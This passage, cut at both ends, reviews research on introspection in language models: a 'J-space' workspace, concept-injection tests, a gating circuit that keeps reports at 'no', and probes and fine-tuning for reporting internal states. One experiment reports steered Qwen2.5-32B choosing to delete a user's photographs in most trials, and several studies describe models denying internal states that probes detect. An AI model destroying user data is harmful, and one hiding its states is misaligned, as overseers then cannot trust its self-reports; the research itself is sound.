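Dehaene and Naccache separate two requirements for a conscious machine. The first is global availability, which means the machine can select information and use it flexibly. The second, self-monitoring, is closer to introspection and means the machine can obtain information about itself and use that in its reasoning. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows preliminary signs of the second.

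Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts of the study with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026 and asked for further tests, several of which the team then ran. One request was to test whether anything like ignition happens in the J-space. When a person sees a very faint image, brain activity tends either to die away or to spread suddenly, with little in between.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by mixing the starting vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at about the depth where readable words first appear. The whole activation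 switched abruptly, and the J-space part did so only slightly more sharply, so the effect is not specific to the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 words were facets of one idea. The team then had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-space once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens showed as many separate words. Butlin and colleagues caution that the lens may also miss concepts, which would make these counts too low.

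Another requested test required the model to resist an automatic response. The researchers gave it 63 descriptions, such as one of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed "France" from the J-space in the earlier part of the middle layers, the model could still name France when asked to. But when it was supposed to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. In this test, the model needed the J-space to hold back the automatic answer.

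Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test based on conditioning experiments, in which people seem to need awareness to connect two events with a gap between them. Lindsey proposed giving Claude sequences in which the first word determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent.

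They also suspect that the J-space has limits like those of human introspection, citing Claude's incorrect account of how it adds. Consistent with this, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but not the procedure that produced them.

### Stating a content and knowing that one has it

Most of the evidence on the J-space concerns statements that use a mental state to talk about something else, such as "The kettle is boiling", rather than statements about the state itself, such as "I was thinking about the kettle".

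In the language experiment, the researchers asked about a Spanish passage, and the model answered "French". As in the restaurant example, the altered representation determined the answer, but nothing suggests that the model could tell that representation apart from the text. The line-length questions have the same limitation, because they are about the text and anyone could answer them by counting.

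The contents of the J-space also don't always match what the rest of the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the lens. But the output of a probe that excluded the J-space hardly changed, although it changed a great deal when the model was shown real Python code. A model that reported what was in its J-space might therefore say "Python" while most of its processing still represented JavaScript.

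Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), claims more than these experiments showed when it states that Claude, if asked what it's thinking about, "will tell you what's in the J-space". The researchers showed that changing particular words in the J-space changes particular answers, but not that a model's free description of its thoughts matches what the lens finds. In one experiment, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". They could have asked the model afterwards which fruit it had thought of, since the answer would not be in the text. They could also have swapped "orange" for "lemon" in the J-space during the copying to see whether the later answer changed to match.

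Some words in the lens seem to describe the model's own activity. During the citrus task, the lens also showed "thinking", "imagery" and "focused". These could represent a mental act, as the second-order condition requires, but they may just represent the instruction, which was to concentrate.

The most suggestive example came from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The bridge still appeared in the lens, along with "damn" and words beginning with "fail". Across 40 concepts, the "fail" words appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for evidence of error monitoring, describe this as something similar.

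If the model has registered that it failed, it has represented something about its own state. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The words might be a response to being told not to think of something, regardless of whether the model succeeds. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call their interpretation tentative. More generally, they say it is unclear whether J-space representations are about other internal states or are ordinary representations in a more accessible form.

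Removing the strongest J-space contents from part of the middle layers changed how Claude described its own experience. It still wrote fluently about its stream of consciousness, but in a more detached and mechanical way. Its descriptions of the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, and the change in Claude's self-descriptions is not evidence that those descriptions reported its own states.

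## Internal information that does not reach the answer

A model can answer "no" when asked whether something was injected into its activations, even though a probe finds clear traces of the injection there. Perhaps the model begins to form a "yes" and later layers cancel it before the output, in which case a different prompt or a small change inside the network might lead the model to report the injection. Or perhaps nothing in the network connects the trace to the words of the answer. The model has some access to the injected state only in the first case, but it gives the same answer in both, and a probe can detect the injection equally well in both.

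### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of suppression in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model they steered during one turn of a conversation and questioned in the next. In an earlier account of the experiment, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.15 per cent without an injection and 0.52 per cent after a "cat" injection. The probability more than tripled, but nearly every reply would still have been a denial. With the document on introspection in the prompt, the same injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.76 to 53 per cent.

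The researchers used the logit lens to see where in the network the "yes" appeared. They had injected the vectors at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the probability of "yes" began to rise only at about layer 48. On injected runs, it came close to 100 per cent around layer 60, then dropped sharply over the last two or three layers.

A high reading at layer 60 doesn't show detection by itself. According to vgel.me, part of the rise also appears, more weakly, without an injection, so the evidence is the difference between injected and ordinary runs. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also didn't change anything in the last layers, so they saw the signal fade but didn't show what removes it. They suggest three explanations, which they didn't test: training on human feedback may discourage unusual claims, text in which an AI introspects is rare, or the model answers unfamiliar questions with a cautious "no".

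### What the prompt changes

The document that helped so much explained how stored keys and values carry information forward, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other prompts make it doubtful that the model understood the explanation and used it. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so chance is 50.

| Model and question | No document | Document on introspection |
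|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, told correctly that its activations may change | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 32B, told wrongly that its weights may change | about 52 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, told correctly | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told correctly | 75.2 | 37.9 |

Qwen 32B did better with a false description of the intervention than with a true one. It also reached 84 per cent accuracy when it was asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and given a document of meaningless filler text. The document lowered Llama's accuracy. An accuracy below 50 per cent means that injections made Llama less likely to say yes.

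Changing the wording of a prompt can therefore lead a model to report information it otherwise would not, but nobody can yet predict which wording will work in a given model. The question about salience is also easier to answer than one about interference. An injected concept is salient in the activations by design, so a model could answer yes for that reason without detecting the interference.

The controls are fairly good. Injections moved answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the introspection question, which asks about injections. But on questions that already confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections shifted answers toward "yes" by up to 25.8 points. The introspection question shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts it shifted less than the confusing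 questions did.

### Recovering the concept

If the model has information about what was injected, it should be able to pick the concept from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, stopped the injection, then showed the model a numbered list of the nine in shuffled order and asked it to identify the injected concept by number. This is a better test than asking for the word, because a leftover tendency to say "death" does not directly favour the digit 4, even when "death" is fourth on the list.

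The score is the mutual information, in bits, between the model's choice and the injected concept, which is how much the choice reveals about the concept. A perfect score would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the accurate description of the injection, the score rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 bits with it. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to six without the document and to four with it. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, equivalent to about three options. Under that prompt, the readout was correct for "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and for "death" 89 per cent, but never for "cats" or "bread". These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62, and the information was weaker in the model's actual output.

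Lederman and Mahowald's objection about leftover effects of steering applies here too. An injected concept could remain active in the stored keys and values and draw attention to the matching item in the list, even if the model had not noticed the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and add that the choice of concept was most informative under a prompt where detection was at chance. This weakens the case for treating the choice as evidence that the model noticed the injection. Across all 24 prompts, Qwen 32B tended to detect injections better where it also identified the concept better (a correlation of 0.68), but the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

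The content is therefore present and can influence a choice. It is unclear whether the model recognises the content as injected, and the same question remains open for the content-agnostic account of detection.

### A circuit that keeps the answer at "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism behind such denials in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Jack Lindsey is one of the authors. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced how each injection affected the choice between "yes" and "no". They describe a chain with three steps:

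1. The injection activates "evidence carriers", features in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of these. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to things like interjections.
2. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. By default the gates push the answer towards "no".
3. When the gates are quiet enough, the model reports an injection.

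These gates are features in the MLPs, unlike the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found in smaller models. The strongest gate is most active when no vector is injected, and its activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract it.

When the researchers left the injection in place but returned the gates to their ordinary levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' levels from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. For six concepts, switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Switching off the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" made no meaningful difference. An injection seems to make this model answer "yes" mainly by suppressing the gates, which otherwise push it towards "no".

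This is stronger evidence for a suppressed report than the logit lens provides, because the researchers changed the components that suppress the answer. It also suggests a possible source of the yes-bias on odd questions. Many of the gates are active just before or during negative answers to questions in general. If an injection weakens features that promote negative answers across many topics, it could produce a "yes" to any question with a weak default answer, including whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. That bias appeared in Qwen3-235B, a different model, so the link is speculative. Researchers could test it by measuring the same gates in Gemma while it answers the cow question under an injection.

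Gemma's base model lacks a working version of the circuit. It reported an injection on 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about 40 per cent of trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released every training stage, the ability to detect injections appeared when training moved to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training only on the preferred answers did not produce it, nor did training on pairs in which the preferred and rejected labels were shuffled.

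This result can be reconciled with Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that the same stage of training made OLMo deny disturbances it could locate. Both would follow if preference training gives the model a strong tendency to answer "no" by default. That tendency would eliminate false alarms, making a "yes" informative, but it would also hide every disturbance too weak to overcome it.

### How much the default hides

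Macar and colleagues weakened the default in two ways, one of which was to remove from the activations the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Their theory was that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. At a low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The rate of both noticing and correctly naming the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent.

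The gain in detection may come entirely from a lower threshold for saying yes. Suppose the model says yes when some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, and the quantity has the same bell-shaped spread on trials with and without an injection. A detection rate of 63.8 per cent with 7.3 per cent false alarms then puts the quantity's averages on the two kinds of trial 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the averages stay fixed and the threshold rises until only 10.8 per cent of injections get a "yes", false alarms fall to about 0.1 per cent, close to the zero the researchers observed. On this reading, the original model could separate the two kinds of trial just as well, but its answers did not show this.

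The researchers' other method was to train a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to an MLP's output on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At layer 29, where it worked best, it raised the rate of detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points, still with no false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold enough to get these gains would normally produce some false alarms.

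A bias vector is informative about suppression because it is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't contain any information about the trial. It also helped with injections at layers after 29, which could not have affected the layer where the vector was added. The network must already have been able to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, and the vector only changed how the rest of the network responded. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mostly amplifies existing parts of the network and makes the model report more assertively.

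Some caution is still needed about the 75 points. With the vector in place, the main gate matters less and later features take over part of its role, so the improved reports don't come simply from removing suppression of the original circuit. Trials without an injection can't show whether a model given both an injection and this vector would also claim to feel hands.

### Eight models that report nothing

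Other models show no sign of an answer waiting to come out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. It took ordinary benchmark questions, altered the model's activations while it read one, and asked whether its computation had changed. Four controls help to interpret the answers:

- **Sham trials**, which leave the activations alone, show how often a model reports a change anyway.
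- **Matched perturbations** use a random direction that disturbs the model's next-word predictions about as much as the real intervention does. A model that reacts only to general disruption should respond equally to both.
- **A text-only observer**, an unaltered copy of the model, sees only the visible text. Anything it can work out doesn't require introspection.
- **A trained positive**, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report such interventions, shows whether the test would pick up a correct report if a model gave one.

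The trained copy answered all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials correctly, although the trials used directions it had not seen in training. The ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials. A probe distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral at the altered layer, and made no errors on held-out trials at the later layers tested. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

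That conclusion does not rule out suppression. Qwen answered "no change" on every trial it answered properly, and a constant answer always has an AUROC of exactly 0.500. If the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent, as in the "cat" example, this measure would have missed it. Running thousands more trials would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal a signal that never changes the chosen word.

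Qwen also had to state its confidence in its answer, which averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. The AUROC for distinguishing the two by confidence was 0.647, meaning there was about a 65 per cent chance that Qwen was less confident on a randomly chosen altered trial than on a randomly chosen sham trial. This was the largest of eight such results and was not corrected for that selection, but its lower confidence limit was 0.572, above the chance level of 0.5.

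The disturbance therefore affects what Qwen writes. This may not be introspection, because disturbed activations could make a model less sure of everything. To test whether the drop in confidence depends on the question being about Qwen's own computation, researchers could ask it, under the same intervention, how confident it is that Paris is the capital of France.

GLM-4-9B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B reported a change more often under the matched perturbation, which used a random direction, than under the intended intervention. GLM-4-9B reported one on 38 per cent of random-direction trials, compared with 6.7 per cent of altered trials and 4 of 88 sham trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* attributes this to general disruption, which may be right. But some of these models do report a change under certain kinds of disturbance, so the absence of reports can't be a general property of them.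 The matching worked only for Qwen. In Mistral, the random direction had about 40 per cent more impact than the intervention, and in the other six models only the size of the vector was equal.

### An injected pain state

An arbitrary change to a model's activations might go unreported because it doesn't mean anything to the model. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) applied the same method to a state that clearly affects behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models did neutral tasks.

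The injection changed the models' choices. In one test, the model had to press one of two buttons, one that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5-32B never deleted the photographs without an injection. It deleted them 80.2 per cent of the time with the pain direction, 29.2 per cent with the sadness direction and 22.5 per cent with a random direction of the same length.

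Ferrara asked the models about their state in a new turn, offering five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. The models answered twice, once with the vector applied again to the earlier text and once from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain direction, with or without an adapter that discourages denials of feeling. Llama had the best result among the smaller models, naming pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also named pain in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. A probe at the position where the report begins, however, distinguished pain from sadness at least 98 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on 80 tasks, the models correctly named the injected state on all 40 new tasks, even though the text was identical in all conditions.

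Asking the models while the injection was still active changed little. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of its reports. At a higher strength, the models often did not answer the question and wrote self-loathing prose instead. Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of these reports, but also in 38.3 per cent of its judgements about a neutral passage by someone else. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain significantly more often about itself than about the passage, by 2.2 percentage points.

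The word "pain" may be part of the problem. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" under the pain direction, words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" became common. Words for physical pain appeared in none of 160 completions across all the directions tested. A model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain" from the list. The choice of word can't explain everything, because Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports from the main experiment.

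Ferrara also examined the probabilities behind the answers, which can show an effect even when a model always answers "no". In Llama, injecting "ocean" raised the log-probability of the ocean option by 2.22 and injecting joy raised that of its own option by 1.06, while pain lowered its own by 0.01. These shifts include any effect of clues in the altered text. In Qwen2.5-7B, joy, calm and the topics "ocean" and "music" affected the probabilities beyond what the text explained, but pain and sadness did not. At the higher strength, Qwen2.5-32B named fear in 15.8 per cent of its reports about itself and never in its judgements of the neutral passage.

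This is some of the better evidence for a selective gap, because the method was the same and the probe could read every state. The adapter didn't close the gap. It made Qwen2.5-7B choose "a pattern with no emotional character" on at least 90 per cent of trials under one wording, including sham trials, but the model never chose pain. Weakening the denial of feelings changed only the default answer here, whereas weakening refusals in Gemma had brought out reports that depended on the injection.

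### What a successful probe leaves open

Both of these studies treat a high probe score as a sign that the model had something to report, but Rubin and colleagues give a reason to be careful with that inference. In their nine-sentence test, a probe on an untrained OLMo 3 32B was right 37.2 per cent of the time, against 11.3 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. An untrained network has nothing resembling knowledge of its own states, but a disturbance still changes its activations as it spreads, and a classifier can learn to recognise those changes from a few hundred labelled examples.

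Such a classifier may also depend on details of the format. Some of the researchers' probes, trained on networks with random weights, were right on new numbered sentences 20.6 to 28.9 per cent of the time. When they removed the numbering from the same text, accuracy fell to between 11.1 and 12.2 per cent, about chance. The information might still have been there in another form, but the probes had learned something narrower than which sentence was disturbed.

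The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depended on the layer where the injection was made. At layer 6, the trained model did poorly, but the probe was still right 83.1 per cent of the time. At layer 0, both did well, so internal information in the same model can appear to reach the answer from one layer but not from another.

Since the probe succeeded long before the model could answer, ordinary training on text can apparently create a path from internal information to the answer. But a model early in training may be unable to answer any question about a numbered list. Rubin and colleagues could check this by asking the early checkpoint which sentence mentions a dog. If it couldn't answer that either, its failure to report disturbances would be weak evidence about introspection.

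### Training models to report injections

Fine-tuning can make small models report injections very well. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) used DeepSeek-7B, which before training detected and named only 1 of 240 injections and gave 4 false alarms in 60 trials. Each injection affected only the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. Training used 40 concepts and an adapter on the attention matrices, with target replies such as "I detect an injected thought about castle".

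On 20 new concepts, the trained model detected 95 per cent of injections at every strength. It named the right concept 85 per cent of the time at the lowest strength and 55 per cent at the highest, where it often got stuck repeating itself. It raised no false alarms in 60 trials with nothing injected, but these are weaker evidence than 60 distinct tests would be. Although one trial was run for each concept, the concept was never injected, so the trials differed only in the wording of the question and any randomness in the reply.

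A later version of the study, with David Africa as co-author, covers seven models. Macar and colleagues report that the models reached up to 95.5 per cent detection and 71.2 per cent correct naming on new concepts, and they take this to support their view that models have more introspective ability than they show. Ferrara points out that the study also found the skill transferred only to concepts whose vectors were close to those used in training. This seems more like a new classifier learned in training than an ability the models already had.

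Ferrara's own training experiment points the same way. Ferrara trained an adapter to report six states, including pain and fear, then tested it on five others. Llama never named the new states. Qwen2.5-7B named them on 0 to 6 per cent of trials and always called sadness "pain", the closest state it had learned. But Qwen correctly named anger on 51 per cent of trials when the question was worded differently from the one used in training. Training also rewarded only the six labels and "nothing", which could teach a model to avoid other labels even if it could tell the states apart.

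Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained three Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had an injection. They then tested whether the models could tell which of two injections was stronger, without training them on this second task. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training, averaged over many layers and strengths. Guessing would score 10 on the first task and 50 on the second.

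| Model | Finding the sentence | Comparing strengths | Best single setting for finding the sentence, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 → 60.6 | 30.2 → 47.8 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 → 34.7 | 41.6 → 42.5 | 100 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 → 28.3 | 44.1 → 48.1 | 100 |

Hahami and colleagues say training "unlocks" an ability the models already had. This is plausible for the two larger models, since each could already find the sentence every time at some setting, and training widened the range of settings at which it succeeded. Llama 1B did not do well at any setting before training, so training seems more likely to have created its ability.

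They also present the second task as evidence that the models learned a general way of reading their own disturbances. Their headline figure is Llama 1B's rise from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, in a version of the training where the model also had to name the concept. Each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a model that ignored the injections would score 50 per cent, and Llama 1B therefore rose only to about chance. Its starting score of 30 suggests that it was already sensitive to strength but tended to pick the weaker injection, and that training mostly removed this tendency. At its best setting the trained model compared strengths perfectly, so something transferred, but the averages don't support a general skill.

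Training on random noise vectors raised Llama 1B to only 14.9 per cent on the first task and did not improve the larger models. If the models already had an unused detector for any unusual activation, training on noise might have been enough to make them use it.

### Did training reveal a path or build one?

A model that reports injections after training may already have had the necessary connections. Its success doesn't show whether it did, because a large enough adapter could build all of them during training. Ferrara makes the same point about the adapter that learned to name pain. That adapter modified the attention matrices, which determine what information each position gets from earlier ones, so it could have either created a connection or enabled an existing one.

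Success without any change to the weights is the clearest evidence that a path from the internal information to the answer already exists. When a document in the prompt makes Qwen 32B say "yes" far more often on injected trials, the connections must already be there, whether or not the "yes" counts as introspection. Success with a fixed bias vector is almost as strong evidence, for the reason given earlier. Success with an adapter is much weaker evidence, and nobody seems to have found a prompt that makes these models name pain.

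For cases where only an adapter works, several experiments could help.

Researchers could check whether training a model to report injections relies on parts that already worked before training. They could fine-tune Gemma to report injections, then hold the original gates at their ordinary levels. If the reports stopped, training had strengthened the old circuit. If they continued, the model had found another way to produce them. Atkinson and colleagues made a similar comparison for preferences, between the components behind models' choices and those behind their reports. They warn that their method can distinguish groups of models but can't diagnose a single model, so a similar analysis of injections would need many training runs.

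Ferrara proposes recording how the pain injection changes the activations where the report begins, then inserting that difference into a run without an injection, in both the untrained model and the trained one. If only the trained model names pain, then the information reached both models, but the untrained one lacks a way to turn it into words. Repeating the test layer by layer would show where the two models start to differ. Ferrara has already tried inserting the plain pain direction at one token, and the untrained models named pain no more often than chance. But that direction is a cruder signal than the state that builds up over a whole steered passage, and no trained model has gone through the same test.

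OLMo's early checkpoint contains the trace of a disturbance but can't report it, while the final base model can report it. To test whether fine-tuning only reveals existing paths from the trace to the answer, researchers could give both models the same small amount of fine-tuning on a different kind of report, such as the strength of the disturbance. If it does, the final model should learn much faster. Equal speed would suggest that fine-tuning builds what it needs from the traces present. Both models would first need some practice with ordinary questions about the list, because the early model would also have to learn the answer format.

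Even if a path to the answer exists, it may not start from the state that researchers have in mind. A model rewarded for correct reports will use whatever predicts the right answer. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and others in which models reported an internal signal accurately by relying on something correlated with it. In that work, training on interventions reduced this reliance. Singh and colleagues raise the concern that trained reports of preferences may come from stored facts about the model. That concern doesn't apply to injections, because a model can't work out from memorised facts what researchers will inject on a particular trial.

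## How an experiment could tell selective from absent introspection

A single report shown to depend on an internal state refutes the claim that a model has no introspective access. To show that access is selective, researchers need one state that the model can report and another that it fails to report, even though the second state was present and the model had a fair chance to report it.

No number of failed tests can prove that a model can't introspect at all, because it might still be able to report a state that no one has tested. Aoki and colleagues accept this about their own task, in which models had to raise a score computed from their activations while repeating a fixed sentence. They write that failure doesn't rule out privileged access, though success would be evidence of it.

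### How much a failure can show

A model that never reports a state in 100 trials might still report it occasionally. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no reports in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100 and p = 0.03, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 100 trials without a report are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a report.

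Ferrara gives such limits for the injected emotions. The smaller models had 120 trials in each of 108 conditions involving pain, sadness or fear. In 106 of these conditions, there was no trial where the model named the injected emotion with the vector applied but not from the text alone, which puts the true rate of such trials below 2.5 per cent in each condition. The other two conditions each had one such trial, so their limit is 3.9 per cent.

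A limit can also apply to a score such as AUROC. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude any effect larger than a chosen margin, and finds its models within 0.15 percentage points of chance. But this figure covers only the words the models chose, and a constant answer like Qwen's "no change" can hide a shift in the model's output probabilities.

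A model's failure to report a state is also weak evidence of a limit on introspection unless the test would have detected a correct report. If a copy of the model trained to give such reports passes the test, the scoring works, but the ordinary model may still have misunderstood the question. The failure is stronger evidence if the ordinary model can report some other state when asked in the same way. That success is also needed to show selective access, which requires that the model can report some states but not others.

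### A matched comparison of four variables

Here is one way to design the experiment. The example is invented. Researchers pick four variables inside one model: the topic it is thinking about (ocean or forest), the word it plans to end a line with (one of two rhymes), the emotional tone of its processing (joyful or sad), and the length of the line it is writing (short or long). They then go through these steps:

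1. **Set the variable.** While the model reads a neutral text, they add a vector for one of the two values. The vectors for both values disturb the model equally, so noticing a disturbance doesn't help it say which value it has.
2. **Remove the vector before asking.** If the vector stayed on, it could change how the model reads the question.
3. **Ask for a forced choice.** The model answers A or B, and the researchers shuffle which letter stands for which value. They record the scores of both letters as well as the chosen one.
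4. **Compute an AUROC for each variable.** This is the chance that the model favours "ocean" more strongly on a randomly chosen ocean trial than on a randomly chosen forest trial. A constant preference for one value cancels out.

The comparison is fair only if the variables are alike in other ways. A probe trained on the same number of examples for each variable should decode all four about equally well at the token where the answer begins. The variables should influence the model's behaviour to a similar degree, and the interventions should be about the same size. The variables should also be equally easy to name, which researchers can check by showing the model a passage that is plainly about the ocean, or plainly sad, and asking it to choose between the same two labels.

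Researchers will rarely be able to match all of these quantities at once, because a stronger intervention changes several of them together. Even "the same size" can mean equal length or equal effect on the model's output. Ferrara scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain vector did, to within 3 per cent, which generally requires vectors of different lengths. Rubin and colleagues warn that vectors of equal length, relative to typical activations, may not be equally disruptive. When researchers can't match two variables exactly, they should give the advantage to the one they expect the model not to report. For example, if tone is easier to decode than topic and influences behaviour more, differences in decodability and influence can't explain why the model reports only the topic.

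Each control then removes a different rival explanation.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sham trials, with no intervention | The model gives the same answer anyway |
| Random vectors, matched for disruption | The model reacts to any disturbance |
| Unrelated questions under the same intervention | The vector pushes the model towards an answer whatever the question |
| Prompt-only changes | The model reports anything unusual, including an odd text |
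| A text-only observer | Someone could infer the answer from the visible text |
| Another model, trained on the same examples | The model has learned a pattern that an outsider could learn too |

The last two depend on how good the outside observer is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compares a model's report with the best of three observers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible text. Its experiments used only the copy, which it calls the weakest of the three. That doesn't matter much when models fail to beat even the copy, but a successful report would have to beat all three. By the standard of Song and colleagues, it would have to beat any outside method that needs no more computation than the model itself.

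None of these controls fully excludes causal bypass, though shuffled letters help a little. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also proposes weakening the intervention step by step and estimating how well the model would still detect it once its ordinary output no longer changes. If the model still reports the intervention at that point, its reports are hard to attribute to altered text or to a general push on its words.

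### What each explanation predicts

The table gives invented AUROC values for the four variables. The "Changed?" column covers a separate question, whether anything was altered, and is scored against sham trials. For the last column, researchers repeat the forced choice for tone and line length after weakening the model's tendency to deny unusual states, for example with a fixed vector like the one Macar and colleagues trained.

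| Explanation | Topic | Planned word | Tone | Line length | Changed? | Tone and length, denials weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform weak access | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Selective access | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | varies | 0.50 |
| Access to all four, two suppressed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | varies | 0.80 |
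| Anomaly detection alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Selective access and suppression give the same scores in every column except the last. A value of 0.50 in that column shows only that this way of weakening denials didn't help, and another might. To affect these scores, suppression would have to shrink the difference between trials before the output, as seems to happen to the "yes" in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A fixed preference for one answer doesn't change them, because it affects all trials equally.

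Small samples could easily make the first two rows hard to tell apart. With 100 trials for each value, a model with no access would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 per cent of experiments, so a true 0.60 would be hard to recognise. With 1,000 trials for each value, the range narrows to about 0.475 to 0.525. Access also isn't shown to be selective just because one variable is significantly above chance and another isn't. With 100 trials per value, 0.59 would be significant and 0.55 would not, but the difference between them could easily be noise, so researchers have to test the difference itself.

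Ferrara's experiments are probably the closest to this design so far. They used sadness, fear and pain vectors of the same length, with identical tasks and questions. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered models named sadness or fear 2 to 30 percentage points more often when asked about themselves than when asked about a neutral passage. For pain, the difference was at most 2.2 points. When Ferrara injected vectors at an early layer and offered only two options, the models' choices shifted towards sadness, joy and topics such as the ocean, but not towards pain.

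### Whether a report follows its own state

With several variables, researchers can also check whether each report depends on the state it is supposed to describe. Martorell and Bianchi did this in *Don't Ask* (2026) for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They gave eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was, and compared the rating with a probe for each of the four states. They kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next.

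When the researchers steered a model along the probe for a state, the model's rating of that state changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases (eight models times four states), which suggests access if each state is considered alone. But the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, and we would expect 8 by chance. A finer measure did find some specificity, though not much, with ratings favouring their own probe more than they would by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing, which an experiment on wellbeing alone would have missed.

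The study also found that the rating question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply. Ratings were related mostly to the state after the question and only weakly to the state before it. Because a model might correctly report a state that the question itself produced, researchers using the four-variable design should read the probes both before the question and where the answer begins.

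### Ruling out difficulty

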